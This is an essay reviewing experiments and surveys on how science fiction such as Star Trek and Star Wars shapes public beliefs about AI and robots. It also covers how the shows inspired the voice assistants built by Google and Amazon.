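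In their review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) still say that time in a story's world changes people "at least temporarily", and they give weaker resistance to persuasion as one likely reason. Green helped to invent the theory, so the review isn't independent support for it. Better support comes from three experiments by Haoran Chu and colleagues, who registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Neuroscience News reports that readers who thought an AI had written a story were less absorbed in the story, argued with it more and took on fewer of its beliefs. These changes occurred together, as the theory predicts.

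All of these experiments used written stories, and Green and Brock measured beliefs about murder, justice and friendship. Their theory also covers films and television, but the effect of watching Data's hearing could be much larger or smaller.

### The same pattern for years

*Cultivation* is the slow drift of a viewer's beliefs towards the world on the screen, after a great many hours of programmes that repeat the same pattern. No single episode has to be gripping, and the viewer may forget every plot, but whatever keeps recurring becomes her idea of how things usually go. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed the idea to explain why people who watched a lot of television tended to see the world as more dangerous than light viewers did. A long-time Star Trek viewer, for example, might come to assume that a machine's faults will show in time for somebody to fix them. Experience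 with real machines or stories with a different pattern could correct that assumption.

Causal evidence for cultivation is scarce, because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch Star Trek for twenty years. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came fairly close with a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2018 and described on Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen from a list.

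In one survey experiment, some people read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered questions about films first, so that they had film robots in mind, and the other half answered them last. Neither the label nor the order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that the label made no difference, and concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

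However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and answering the film questions first made the most experienced viewers even more opposed. Only the second finding is experimental, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched over the years. People who already dislike military machines may enjoy films that match their views. The effect of question order also appeared in only one part of the sample, so it should be treated with some caution until somebody repeats the experiment. Young and Carpenter's public account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the films mattered even to the keenest fans.

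This experiment tested whether a phrase or a reminder, without any viewing, could make old films influence a political opinion, and for most people it did not.

### Whatever comes to mind

*Availability* is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. When somebody asks a viewer about the danger of intelligent machines, she easily recalls a striking scene and takes this ease as a sign that the danger is great. Her estimate would be lower if the scene had been dull or if she had remembered a dozen harmless machines. It may also fall if she notices that her only example is from a film.

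Readers of "Murder at the Mall" may have judged how often stabbings happen partly by how easily they could recall one. The violent death was fresh in their minds, especially if they had been absorbed in the story. Green and Brock didn't separate availability from transportation, so availability may partly explain transportation's effect on readers' judgments.

Young and Carpenter's survey tested this more directly with robots, by reminding people of films through questions about them. If easily remembered films made people afraid of autonomous weapons, the questions should have raised opposition straight away. For most people they didn't, but this doesn't rule out availability. Opposition was already high, so it had less room to rise, and the Terminator may be so familiar that a reminder adds nothing. The survey also asked what people thought of the weapons, and someone can oppose a weapon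 without thinking it likely to turn on its owners.

Interviews can show what people imagine about AI, but not where those ideas came from. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025. None were studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked the students to imagine a bad future with AI and a good one, whether or not they thought either was likely, and asked separately what the students expected to happen.

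The students easily described bad futures, such as machine dictatorships and people fleeing from robots. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. A typical answer was that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures, since the students did hope that machines would cure diseases and take over dangerous work.

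Star Trek might be expected to help here. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a review of the research by one of the two interviewers, describes it as almost the only prominent mainstream exception among many gloomy science fiction stories. A single exception may not be enough, particularly for students born long after the series that made it famous. Good futures may also be harder to describe whatever people have watched, just as they are harder to film. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

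Using real systems gives people examples that don't come from films, and this may change what comes to mind when they imagine the future. Vicsek and Pinter's second group had lived through the arrival of chatbots, and the two researchers suggest that using such tools can change which sources people draw on.

### A first idea of what a robot is

Most people have met far more robots in stories than in life. When someone has no experience of a kind of thing, an invented example can become her idea of the whole category. She sees a fictional robot with a particular shape, job and manner, and assumes that robots in general share some of these features, so she feels she knows what to expect from the next one. This effect should be weaker for people who already know real robots well.

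Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, an effect known as the *uncanny valley*. Mara and Appel, in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), tested whether a story could reduce this unease in 75 people who were about to meet the Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for limbs. Before the meeting, some participants read a short story about the robot, some read a leaflet of facts about it and the rest read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did.

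People who read the leaflet tended to find the robot eerie, as did those who had read nothing, so information alone does not explain why the story put people at ease. A story seems to add something beyond facts, perhaps by placing the robot in a situation that people can understand.

The experiment had about 25 people in each group, though, which is enough to reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.8 of a standard deviation. Small experiments that do find an effect often overestimate it. Mara and Appel also measured first impressions of a single robot. People can find a robot less eerie without believing that it is safe, and a pleasant story would probably make even a badly designed robot seem less eerie.

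In a later experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had 56 students each watch one of two full-length films released in 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory and makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine, and robots play no part in it. The students answered questions about care robots straight afterwards and again about 16 days later.

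Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots are than the other group did, by a full point on a five-point scale. After two weeks the difference was still 0.97 points. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use a care robot, and the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about a third of a point to a gain of about two thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless found an indirect path from the film to willingness. The film raised clarity by 1.00. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more on a scale of how well such robots fitted the student's own values, and each point on that scale went with 0.79 more willingness. Multiplied together, these give

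1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30,

or about a third of a point. However, chance decided only who saw which film. The other two steps are correlations, so students who already liked the idea of care robots may simply have scored higher on everything. If the indirect path is real, something else must have cancelled part of it, since the total effect was smaller. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot may also show people what they dislike about it.

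The gain in clarity also needs careful interpretation, because one question was whether students could name several chores a robot might do for an elderly person, and they had just watched a robot do chores for one. The scale also measured how clear the idea felt, not whether it was correct, so a student could score high after watching *Robot and Frank* with an idea of care robots that no robot on sale would match.

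Students found the two films equally absorbing, and how absorbed each student was made no difference to the results. The change here seems to have come from the film's content and did not require unusually deep absorption.

### How viewers resist

Viewers are less passive than the four routes suggest. The essayists who call droid ownership in Star Wars slavery watched films that treat it as normal. In a review, Pintér finds that science fiction gives people a common frame of reference for thinking about robots and AI, but that its effects on people aren't linear and depend heavily on context.

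A fantastic setting can help people keep a story separate from the real world. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and colleagues, who put the same information in either an ordinary story or a fantastic one and then quizzed readers about real life. Readers used information from both kinds of story, but less from the fantastic one. If this holds for films, Star Wars, with its distant galaxy and mystical Force, should influence beliefs about real machines less than a film about a care robot in an ordinary kitchen. Believable characters may offset some of this difference. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* describes an experiment in which 152 students read a story about a gay man's college reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it.

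Readers also react to who they think wrote a story. In an experiment with 325 participants, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found, like Chu and colleagues, that people became less absorbed in a short story when they believed an AI had written it. The writing itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because readers in Chu's experiments argued with ChatGPT's stories less than with the human versions in two of the three experiments, and no more in the third. So labeling a story as AI-written can weaken its influence, even though labeling one as fiction had no such effect on Green and Brock's students. Perhaps readers expect a novelist to make things up and trust her anyway.

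The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger found that most people in her British research on biotechnology didn't treat science fiction as a simple guide to the future. In Pintér's summary, Kitzinger argues that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming films for the public's fears so they don't have to answer them. Young and Carpenter's survey supports her to some extent. When they asked people to explain their views on autonomous weapons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons. That isn't conclusive, because people don't always know where their opinions came from.

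But someone can reject a forecast and still believe part of it. Vicsek and Pinter's students mostly didn't expect the events of the films to happen, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might. A viewer of a friendly story could likewise dismiss an android like Data as fantasy but still expect a real assistant to be honest and loyal to a lesser degree. Nobody seems to have tested this.

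A story can also have a different effect from the one people fear. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, none of them about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. They didn't reduce people's trust in politics, although conventional wisdom predicted they would. It would be just as risky to assume, without a test, that stories about peaceful machines make people complacent.

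### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments showed anyone Star Trek or Star Wars, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Appel and colleagues mention Data and C-3PO only as examples of robots people know from fiction. Researchers could test the effect directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show one group an episode in which Data keeps his freedom, another the episode in which the M-5 kills hundreds of people, and a third something without machines, then ask everyone how far they would trust an AI system and how much risk they see in it.

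*Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a story of under two minutes about a Golem, an artificial creature, in a village attacked by bandits. The Golem was equally obedient, calm and strong in both versions of the story, but it protected the villagers in one and turned on them in the other. Participants then controlled the Golem's body in virtual reality. The friendly version gave them a stronger feeling that they were the ones moving it. This suggests that a short story can change how people relate to an artificial being even when its abilities stay the same. But feeling in control of a virtual body is very different from trusting a machine that acts for itself.

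Trust is easier to shift without a plot. Drawing on the placebo effect, Pat Pataranutaporn and his colleagues found that a simple statement about an AI, given beforehand, can lead people to see it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job, as he discusses in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023). In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, participants rated their trust in a robot straight after hearing a story about it. But the researchers presented the stories as information about that robot and revealed only later that they were false, so the experiment is closer to a test of rumours than of fiction.

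*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) repeats earlier experiments on moral concern in which people read short descriptions of somebody harming a robot. In some versions the robot, George, can detect and show emotions, and in others it can't. The finding in the title makes it hard to guess how the mistreatment of droids in Star Wars affects viewers, who might see a droid that is hurt on purpose as more like a person, less like one, or both in different respects.

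None of the experiments on robot or AI fiction described here followed people for longer than 16 days, the length of the *Robot and Frank* study. That is long enough to show that the effect wasn't just the mood viewers were in that evening, and it needn't fade steadily afterwards. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, an earlier paper by Appel and Tobias Richter, reports that a story's influence can grow, possibly because people remember a claim for longer than they remember where they heard it. But many viewers first met R2-D2 as children and first used a chatbot decades later. An experiment covering that gap would have to last decades, and its participants would meanwhile see hundreds of other stories and use many real machines.

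## What surveys show about viewers' beliefs

Surveys can measure the current beliefs of people who have watched these stories for decades, but unlike experiments, they can't show whether the stories shaped those beliefs.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked about Star Trek and Star Wars by name in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. They used quotas to bring the sample close to the census for age, education and gender. Before writing the questions, they ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films, looked at pictures of friendlier robots such as R2-D2, and discussed how plausible these portrayals were.

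### How realistic the two franchises seemed

The respondents rated how realistically 15 films, series and games portray AI. For Star Wars, 33% said the portrayal was realistic and 52% said it was unrealistic. For Star Trek, the figures were 37% and 47%. The Terminator films scored about the same as Star Trek, with 35% calling them realistic, so respondents didn't find the friendlier machines much more believable than the ones that kill people. The highest score, 57%, went to *Black Mirror*, a series of separate, often dark stories about technology. *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with the voice of his computer, came second with 54%.

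On a separate question, 33% called the portrayal in Star Wars positive and 5% called it negative. The figures were 31% and 7% for Star Trek, and 16% and 35% for the Terminator films. About half the respondents chose "a mix of both" for Star Trek and for Star Wars, which seems fair because both include helpful and dangerous machines, such as Data and the M-5 in Star Trek, and R2-D2 and the battle droids in Star Wars. Researchers who classify whole films as friendly or frightening miss this mix. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, for example, counts Star Wars as a positive portrayal.

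Nader and colleagues conclude that people find balanced stories more realistic, because many respondents gave a mixed verdict on the three titles that scored highest for realism. Their other figures don't support this. *Men in Black*, Star Wars and Star Trek had the largest shares of mixed verdicts, at 50% or 51%, yet fewer than 37% of respondents called any one of them realistic. A setting close to the present may do more than balance to make a story seem realistic, though the survey didn't test that.

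The respondents' views of real AI were fairly moderate. When asked what AI can do, 51% chose replacing human jobs, 19% taking over the world and 7% feeling emotion (they could choose any number of answers). Optimists about the future of AI outnumbered pessimists by 49% to 20%. When the researchers asked which images came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots, so both kinds of story were familiar.

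### Entertainment as a source of information

In this survey, 560 people said they got information about AI from entertainment and 572 from the news, and many named more than one source. Nader and colleagues found no significant link between naming entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world. If films teach people to expect a takeover, those who named entertainment should have held this belief more often.

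People who named entertainment were more likely to think that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who named the news. One explanation is that anyone who follows the subject at all, through any source, selects more answers in a survey.

This is some evidence against a strong effect of films on belief in takeover, but a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. The question also relied on people knowing where their ideas came from, and it didn't measure how much they watched, as a test of cultivation would need to. Somebody who has seen every episode of Star Trek might still say that she gets her information about AI from the news.

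### How to read "2.8 times more likely"

Nader and colleagues found clearer differences between people who thought that entertainment represents AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. They report that the first group was 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI. The share of optimists in that group was not 2.8 times as large, although most readers would take the figure to mean that.

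In the printed counts, 300 people who thought the portrayals realistic were optimistic and 62 were pessimistic, so 83% of those with a clear view were optimists. Among people who thought the portrayals unrealistic, 77 were optimistic and 44 were pessimistic, so the share was 64%. The first share is 1.3 times the second. It can't be 2.8 times as large, because that would be about 179%.

The figure of 2.8 is an *odds ratio*. The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. Here the odds of optimism are 300 ÷ 62 ≈ 4.84 in one group and 77 ÷ 44 = 1.75 in the other, and

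4.84 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.8.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups don't differ, and a figure below 1 means that the belief is less common in the first group. When few people hold a belief, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages. When most people hold it, as with optimism here, the odds ratio makes the difference look much larger. The percentages are easier to understand, and anyone can work them out from the counts:

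| Belief about real AI | Among people who thought portrayals realistic | Among people who thought them unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |

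People who trusted what they saw on screen were more hopeful about AI, more open to affection for a machine, and less concerned about jobs and surveillance. Nader and colleagues suggest that films are about love stories and destructive robots, while the news covers jobs and privacy.

The paper also reports a significant difference in belief in takeover, but the printed figures give reason for doubt. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the groups didn't really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The paper prints 0.005 for takeover, but a standard test of the four printed counts (108 believers and 347 others in one group, 33 and 142 in the other) gives about 0.19, which is well above that threshold.

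The researchers may have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals are realistic. If the 592 respondents missing from the printed counts were all neutral, including them lowers the p-value to about 0.001, which doesn't match the printed figure either. Only 15% of those 592 ticked takeover, a smaller share than among people who agreed or people who disagreed, and they also ticked jobs and surveillance less often. A significant result that depended on including them would mostly reflect the difference between people who have opinions about AI and people who don't. The safest reading is that the survey didn't show a link between finding the portrayals realistic and expecting a takeover.

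Even the solid differences are hard to interpret, because judging a portrayal realistic already involves a belief about real AI. Someone who thinks real machines will soon be lovable will find a lovable machine on screen realistic, whether or not films gave her that belief. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would link agreement about realism to agreement about affection even if films had no effect.

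### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. The researchers first asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction; two of them named Star Trek, two *The Terminator* and one Star Wars. Fiction may also have influenced people who didn't mention it.

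The respondents then judged four hopes about AI and four matching fears, all taken from English-language stories. They scored each from 1 to 10 for how likely they thought it was and how they felt about it. The researchers counted scores of 8 to 10 as "likely" or "excited" and scores of 1 to 3 as "unlikely" or "concerned".

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Excited | Concerned |
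|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% | 29% | 13% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 35% | 12% | 8% | 51% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| Be the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 11% | 30% |
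| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 8% | 38% |

Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought the first four outcomes likely, but fewer than half called each one likely. More people called them likely than unlikely, and many gave a score in the middle.

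The item about powerful computers represents stories of an uprising, but people can agree with it without expecting one. The computer of the *Enterprise* is more powerful than its crew in many ways and still follows their orders. Some of the 30% who thought the item's outcome likely may have expected nothing worse than that.

Hearing about an outcome and thinking it likely often went together, but not always. More people had heard about computers becoming more powerful than humans than about smarter weapons, but more people thought smarter weapons were likely. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't explain what people expected.

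The "perfect friend" in the survey would listen whenever people needed it to and meet their every desire. Nearly three times as many respondents were concerned about this idea as were excited by it, which surprised the researchers. Audiences have been fond of R2-D2 since 1977, but people can like a machine in a film without wanting one at home.

About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some felt that nobody wanted their opinion, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Others blamed companies and governments, or thought that nobody can stop a technology.

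### Do keen viewers want more technology?

In a University of Delaware survey in the United States, people who often watched science fiction were more supportive of AI than those who didn't watch it, even though many science fiction films show AI going wrong. Among frequent viewers, 67% thought that society should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would do more good than harm.

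That comparison comes from a single round of questions. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned the same Americans more than once to see how their support for AI changed. This is better evidence, because a person's fixed traits can't explain a change as easily as they can explain a difference between two people. Following technology news predicted a change in support. Watching science fiction predicted one only in combination with other factors, such as how closely people followed the news and how often they talked about technology. A film may mean something different to a viewer who has just read about AI in medicine than to one who has read nothing about it.

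In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet. *Mind uploading* would copy a human mind into a computer, and *terraforming* would change another planet so that people could live there. The researchers measured support for each on a scale from 0 to 4. After they adjusted for age, education, politics and several other differences, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among those who seldom watched it, and support for terraforming was about half a point higher.

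Viewers were also slightly more likely to expect terraforming, but viewing had no clear overall link to expecting mind uploading. So science fiction viewers can be more likely to want a technology without being more likely to expect it. Following science news was more strongly linked to both wanting and expecting these technologies.

Terraforming appears in *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*, where a device called Genesis can bring a dead world to life but would destroy any life already there. A viewer might be more attracted to the device's power than impressed by the warning. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it measured how often people watched science fiction in general, not what they watched.

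### The robots people remember

Another way to study years of viewing is to ask people which fictional robots they remember. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films featuring a robot. The more films people recalled, the less anxious they were about robots. Mental Floss's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* lists Star Wars and *The Terminator* among the films participants named most often, and quotes Waddell saying the link held whatever the robots were like. According to Penn State, where the team worked, anxiety was also lower among people who remembered robots that seemed human or that they had felt sorry for.

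Familiarity with film robots may make people calmer about robots even when the film robot is a villain, though it would be surprising if remembering the Terminator had this effect. Another possible explanation is that people who enjoy technology watch more of these films and remember them better. In Penn State's figures, all 379 people named at least one film (160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three), so the study can't show how people who remember no robots feel about them.

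In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) repeated part of this work with 410 American adults of all ages. She asked them what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Then they named as many robot characters as they could, up to nine, from print, screen and games. Finally, they watched a video of a real robot and gave their impressions of it.

Banks found little sign that the characters people remembered shaped their descriptions of robots, which weakens the case that films supply people's basic idea of a robot. Most descriptions shared a small core of ideas, and whether people held those ideas had little to do with how many characters they recalled or what they thought of those characters. But sympathy for fictional robots did seem to carry over to how people judged the real robot as a social being. Banks interprets this as a habit of feeling, built up through many sympathetic characters,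 that a real robot can trigger.

A fan of C-3PO might therefore know that a warehouse robot is a motorized metal arm and still feel a little sorry for it when it drops a box. But Banks asked about the characters before showing the video, so participants may have felt some of that sympathy because they had just thought about them.

### Jobs, control, extinction and conscious chatbots

Despite much discussion, good evidence on public expectations of AI in 2025 and 2026 is hard to find. Research published in those years often relies on older surveys, so the survey dates below matter.

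Job losses were already a widespread fear before chatbots arrived. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* reports that Kelley and colleagues questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Across all eight countries, 53% expected AI to eliminate jobs and 22% expected it to create more jobs. Films and television programmes were a source of information about AI for 40%, slightly fewer than for social media and television reports. One American asked whether nobody watched or read science fiction, and said "It ALWAYS ends badly". But the most common view was that AI could turn out good or bad, depending on what happens, and only 1% thought it wouldn't have much effect on society.

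*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites an official 2023 survey in Britain in which 28% of the public thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. When respondents picked harms from a list, the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. People or companies can cause all three using AI that has no plans of its own.

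O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which both the American public and AI experts wanted more regulation. People who want more rules presumably think somebody can still enforce them, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that machines are about to escape all control. Their view is more consistent with that of the British respondents who felt that companies and governments were deciding without them.

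In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 answers, only 3% were about a threat to humanity's existence, compared with 11% about malicious use and 7% about jobs. The survey covered researchers, not the general public, and fewer than 8% of those invited completed it. Researchers who gave other answers may still think extinction is possible. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty could worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

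*AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a paper by a researcher at Google DeepMind, reviews evidence on what the public believes about AI consciousness. In a 2024 study, a majority of Americans accepted at least some possibility that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have experiences. In a study published in 2025, about 20% of a representative American sample judged that AI with feelings already exists. About 27% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported legal rights for AI. People still attribute far less feeling to AI than to living creatures.

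A person can accept "some possibility" while thinking the idea very unlikely. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 7% thought that AI can feel emotion, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so the 20% doesn't show that belief has nearly tripled.

Comșa describes a small Korean study from 2026 in which people read conversations with a chatbot and judged how likely it was to be conscious. They tended to give higher ratings when the chatbot showed signs of emotion or self-reflection, and lower ratings when it displayed knowledge. By this standard, C-3PO, who worries aloud about his own future, should seem more conscious than the *Enterprise*'s computer, which knows far more. Comșa also cites research in which people who attributed more consciousness to an AI were, if anything, less willing to follow its advice.

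### Star Trek, Star Wars or the Terminator?

Some public beliefs about AI resemble parts of each story. The British respondents thought the most likely hope was that computers will make daily life easier, which is close to life aboard the *Enterprise*. About a fifth of Americans in one survey thought AI with feelings already existed, and such an AI would resemble Data more than the ship's computer. But the fear of losing work to AI rarely appears in Star Trek after "The Ultimate Computer".

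The worries about power look more like Star Wars, where droids rarely threaten anyone on their own initiative and the danger comes from whoever owns or commands them. A participant in Nader and colleagues' focus groups similarly said that AI wouldn't cause a doomsday, but a person using AI might. The British expectation of smarter weapons and the feeling that ordinary people have no say also fit this pattern.

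Fear of a future like the Terminator's is less common. In 2020, 19% of the American respondents thought that AI could take over the world, though they didn't necessarily think it likely. Respondents' expectations seem closest to Star Wars, with a good deal of Star Trek's computer mixed in. In answering the questions they were asked, no respondents showed much concern about whether owners treat their machines fairly.

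This comparison is limited evidence of the stories' influence, because long series contain so many situations that almost any opinion will match one of them. A person who fears mass unemployment could point to Kirk and the M-5, and one who fears a ban on useful machines could point to *Star Trek: Picard*. To test whether the stories influence beliefs, researchers would have to write down beforehand which beliefs each story should produce, then check whether its viewers hold those beliefs more often than similar people who haven't seen it.

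Even if viewers' beliefs closely matched the stories, the public could have influenced the writers rather than the reverse. Writers live in the same society as their audience and draw on its worries. People feared that machines would take their work long before either franchise existed, and a scriptwriter who puts that fear into an episode has borrowed it from the public.

### Who watches, who answers and what has changed

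A *confounder* is something that affects both viewing and belief, and so makes them appear connected. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 people love technology and 500 don't. Of the technology lovers, 60% watch science fiction, and 80% support AI whether or not they watch. Of the others, 20% watch, and 40% support AI whether or not they watch. Even though watching never changes anybody's mind in this example, 70% of viewers support AI, compared with about 53% of non-viewers.

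The viewers are then 300 technology lovers and 100 others. Of these 400 people, 240 + 40 = 280 support AI, or 70%. Of the 600 people who don't watch, 160 + 160 = 320 support it, or 53%. This gap is larger than the one the University of Delaware found, 67% against 55%, although in this example the films changed nobody's opinion.

Age and sex could work in the same way. In Nader and colleagues' survey, men, younger people and people with more education were more optimistic about AI. In Britain, Cave and colleagues found that 48% of men and 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. They suggest this difference exists because science fiction was long aimed at teenage boys. Researchers can adjust for age and sex more easily than for a love of gadgets they didn't measure.

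People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. All the large surveys described here took place online, and many drew on people who had signed up to answer questions for market-research companies. Quotas can give such a panel the right number of 70-year-old women, but those who join may be more comfortable with computers than other women their age. In the eight-country survey, this problem was clearest in Brazil, India and Nigeria, where online panels represent the whole population less well.

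Real AI has changed a great deal since most of these respondents answered. When Nader and colleagues ran their survey in spring 2020, 75% of respondents had never used or encountered a self-driving car, and ChatGPT's release was more than two years away. People rating Star Trek's talking computer then could compare it with a phone assistant that set alarms and often misheard them, while people today might compare it with a chatbot that writes their letters. If researchers repeated the survey and more people called Star Trek realistic, experience with chatbots could explain the whole increase, without any further influence from the show.

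## How the stories reach the people who build, sell and govern AI

The phone assistants available in 2020 resembled Star Trek's computer partly because their makers wanted them to. Stories also reach courtrooms, charities that fund more hopeful fiction, and language models, whose training text includes science fiction.

Comparisons with Star Trek make good headlines, so claims of influence need checking. The best evidence is a decision that someone would have made differently without the story. A maker's later remark that a story inspired them is weaker evidence, and a resemblance that outsiders notice afterwards is very weak evidence.

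### The computer that Google and Amazon wanted

Google drew on Star Trek when developing its voice assistant. Levytam (2011) reported in *Google is Working Around the Clock on Siri Rival Codenamed Majel* that the company was building a competitor to Apple's assistant. Google codenamed it after Majel Barrett-Roddenberry, the actress who voiced the Federation's computer. While the product was still unfinished, Google's Matias Duarte compared the two franchises. He explained that Star Wars has robot personalities like C-3PO, who tries to do things for you, messes up and makes jokes. Google preferred a tool like the *Enterprise*, where people talk to the ship itself.

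Google also built a prototype of the lapel pin that Captain Picard's crew use to communicate, according to 9to5Google (2015). Amit Singhal, who headed Google's search rankings, said he had always wanted one. The company shelved the pin after an early test and never sold it, so it is unlikely to have been marketing.

Singhal told a journalist for Slate (2013) that the Star Trek computer was "not just a metaphor" but the ideal his team was trying to build. The journalist had assumed that all the talk about Star Trek was marketing, and had gone to Google to check. The Star Trek computer came up often in the team's meetings. Somebody might point out that Captain Kirk never pulled out a keyboard to ask a question, and the team would conclude that it had to work harder on speech recognition.

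Singhal remembered the *Star Trek* computer telling people things they needed to know before they asked, but in *The Next Generation* it rarely speaks first. Google built the ability he remembered into Google Now, an app that warned people about traffic before a flight. Such warnings are harmless, but Google's engineers seem to have admired the fictional computer for taking initiative, when its lack of initiative is one of the main reasons it never takes over.

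A scriptwriter can invent both the question for the computer and its answer, but Google had to handle whatever people asked. About 16% of the queries it received on any day were ones it had never seen before, and when its researchers asked more than 100 people what they wanted to know, the questions included "Why does my tooth hurt?" Singhal still predicted that within three years people would ask Google's machine a question at least twice a day and expect a correct answer.

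Amazon's statements are just as clear but came later. The company began developing Alexa, its voice assistant, in 2011 and unveiled the Echo speaker in November 2014. In a 2016 interview broadcast by WBUR (2021), Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that the long-term vision was for Alexa to "become the Star Trek computer". He had played Star Trek with friends almost every day in fourth grade, according to the NZ Herald. David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, called the fictional computer Alexa's "north star", VentureBeat reports. Both men were describing a goal, and Alexa was already successful when they spoke. Their statements are good evidence that Amazon's leaders had Star Trek in mind, but they don't identify a feature that Alexa would otherwise lack.

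In January 2017 Amazon let owners wake the Echo by saying "Computer", which delighted Star Trek fans. Amazon did not officially connect the change with the series, according to IBTimes UK's *Star Trek fans can wake up and command their Amazon Echo*. The connection is plausible, given what Bezos had said the year before, but Amazon could also have chosen the word because it is an obvious name for the device.

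Google and Amazon would probably have built voice assistants without Star Trek. Apple had one on sale while Google was still working on Majel, and the inconvenience of typing on a phone was reason enough to want one. The series seems to have influenced the kind of assistant engineers pictured, one without a face or a comic personality, more than whether anyone would build one. Fortune (2019) lists Google's codename and Alexa's inspiration as examples of the show's influence on the technology industry, and the evidence for that narrower claim is good.

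### Star Wars robots that can't leave the script

Disney, which owns Star Wars, made the opposite choice from Google and builds robots for their personality. Its BDX droids are walking robots modeled on Star Wars droids, and Disney lists reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, among the technologies behind them.

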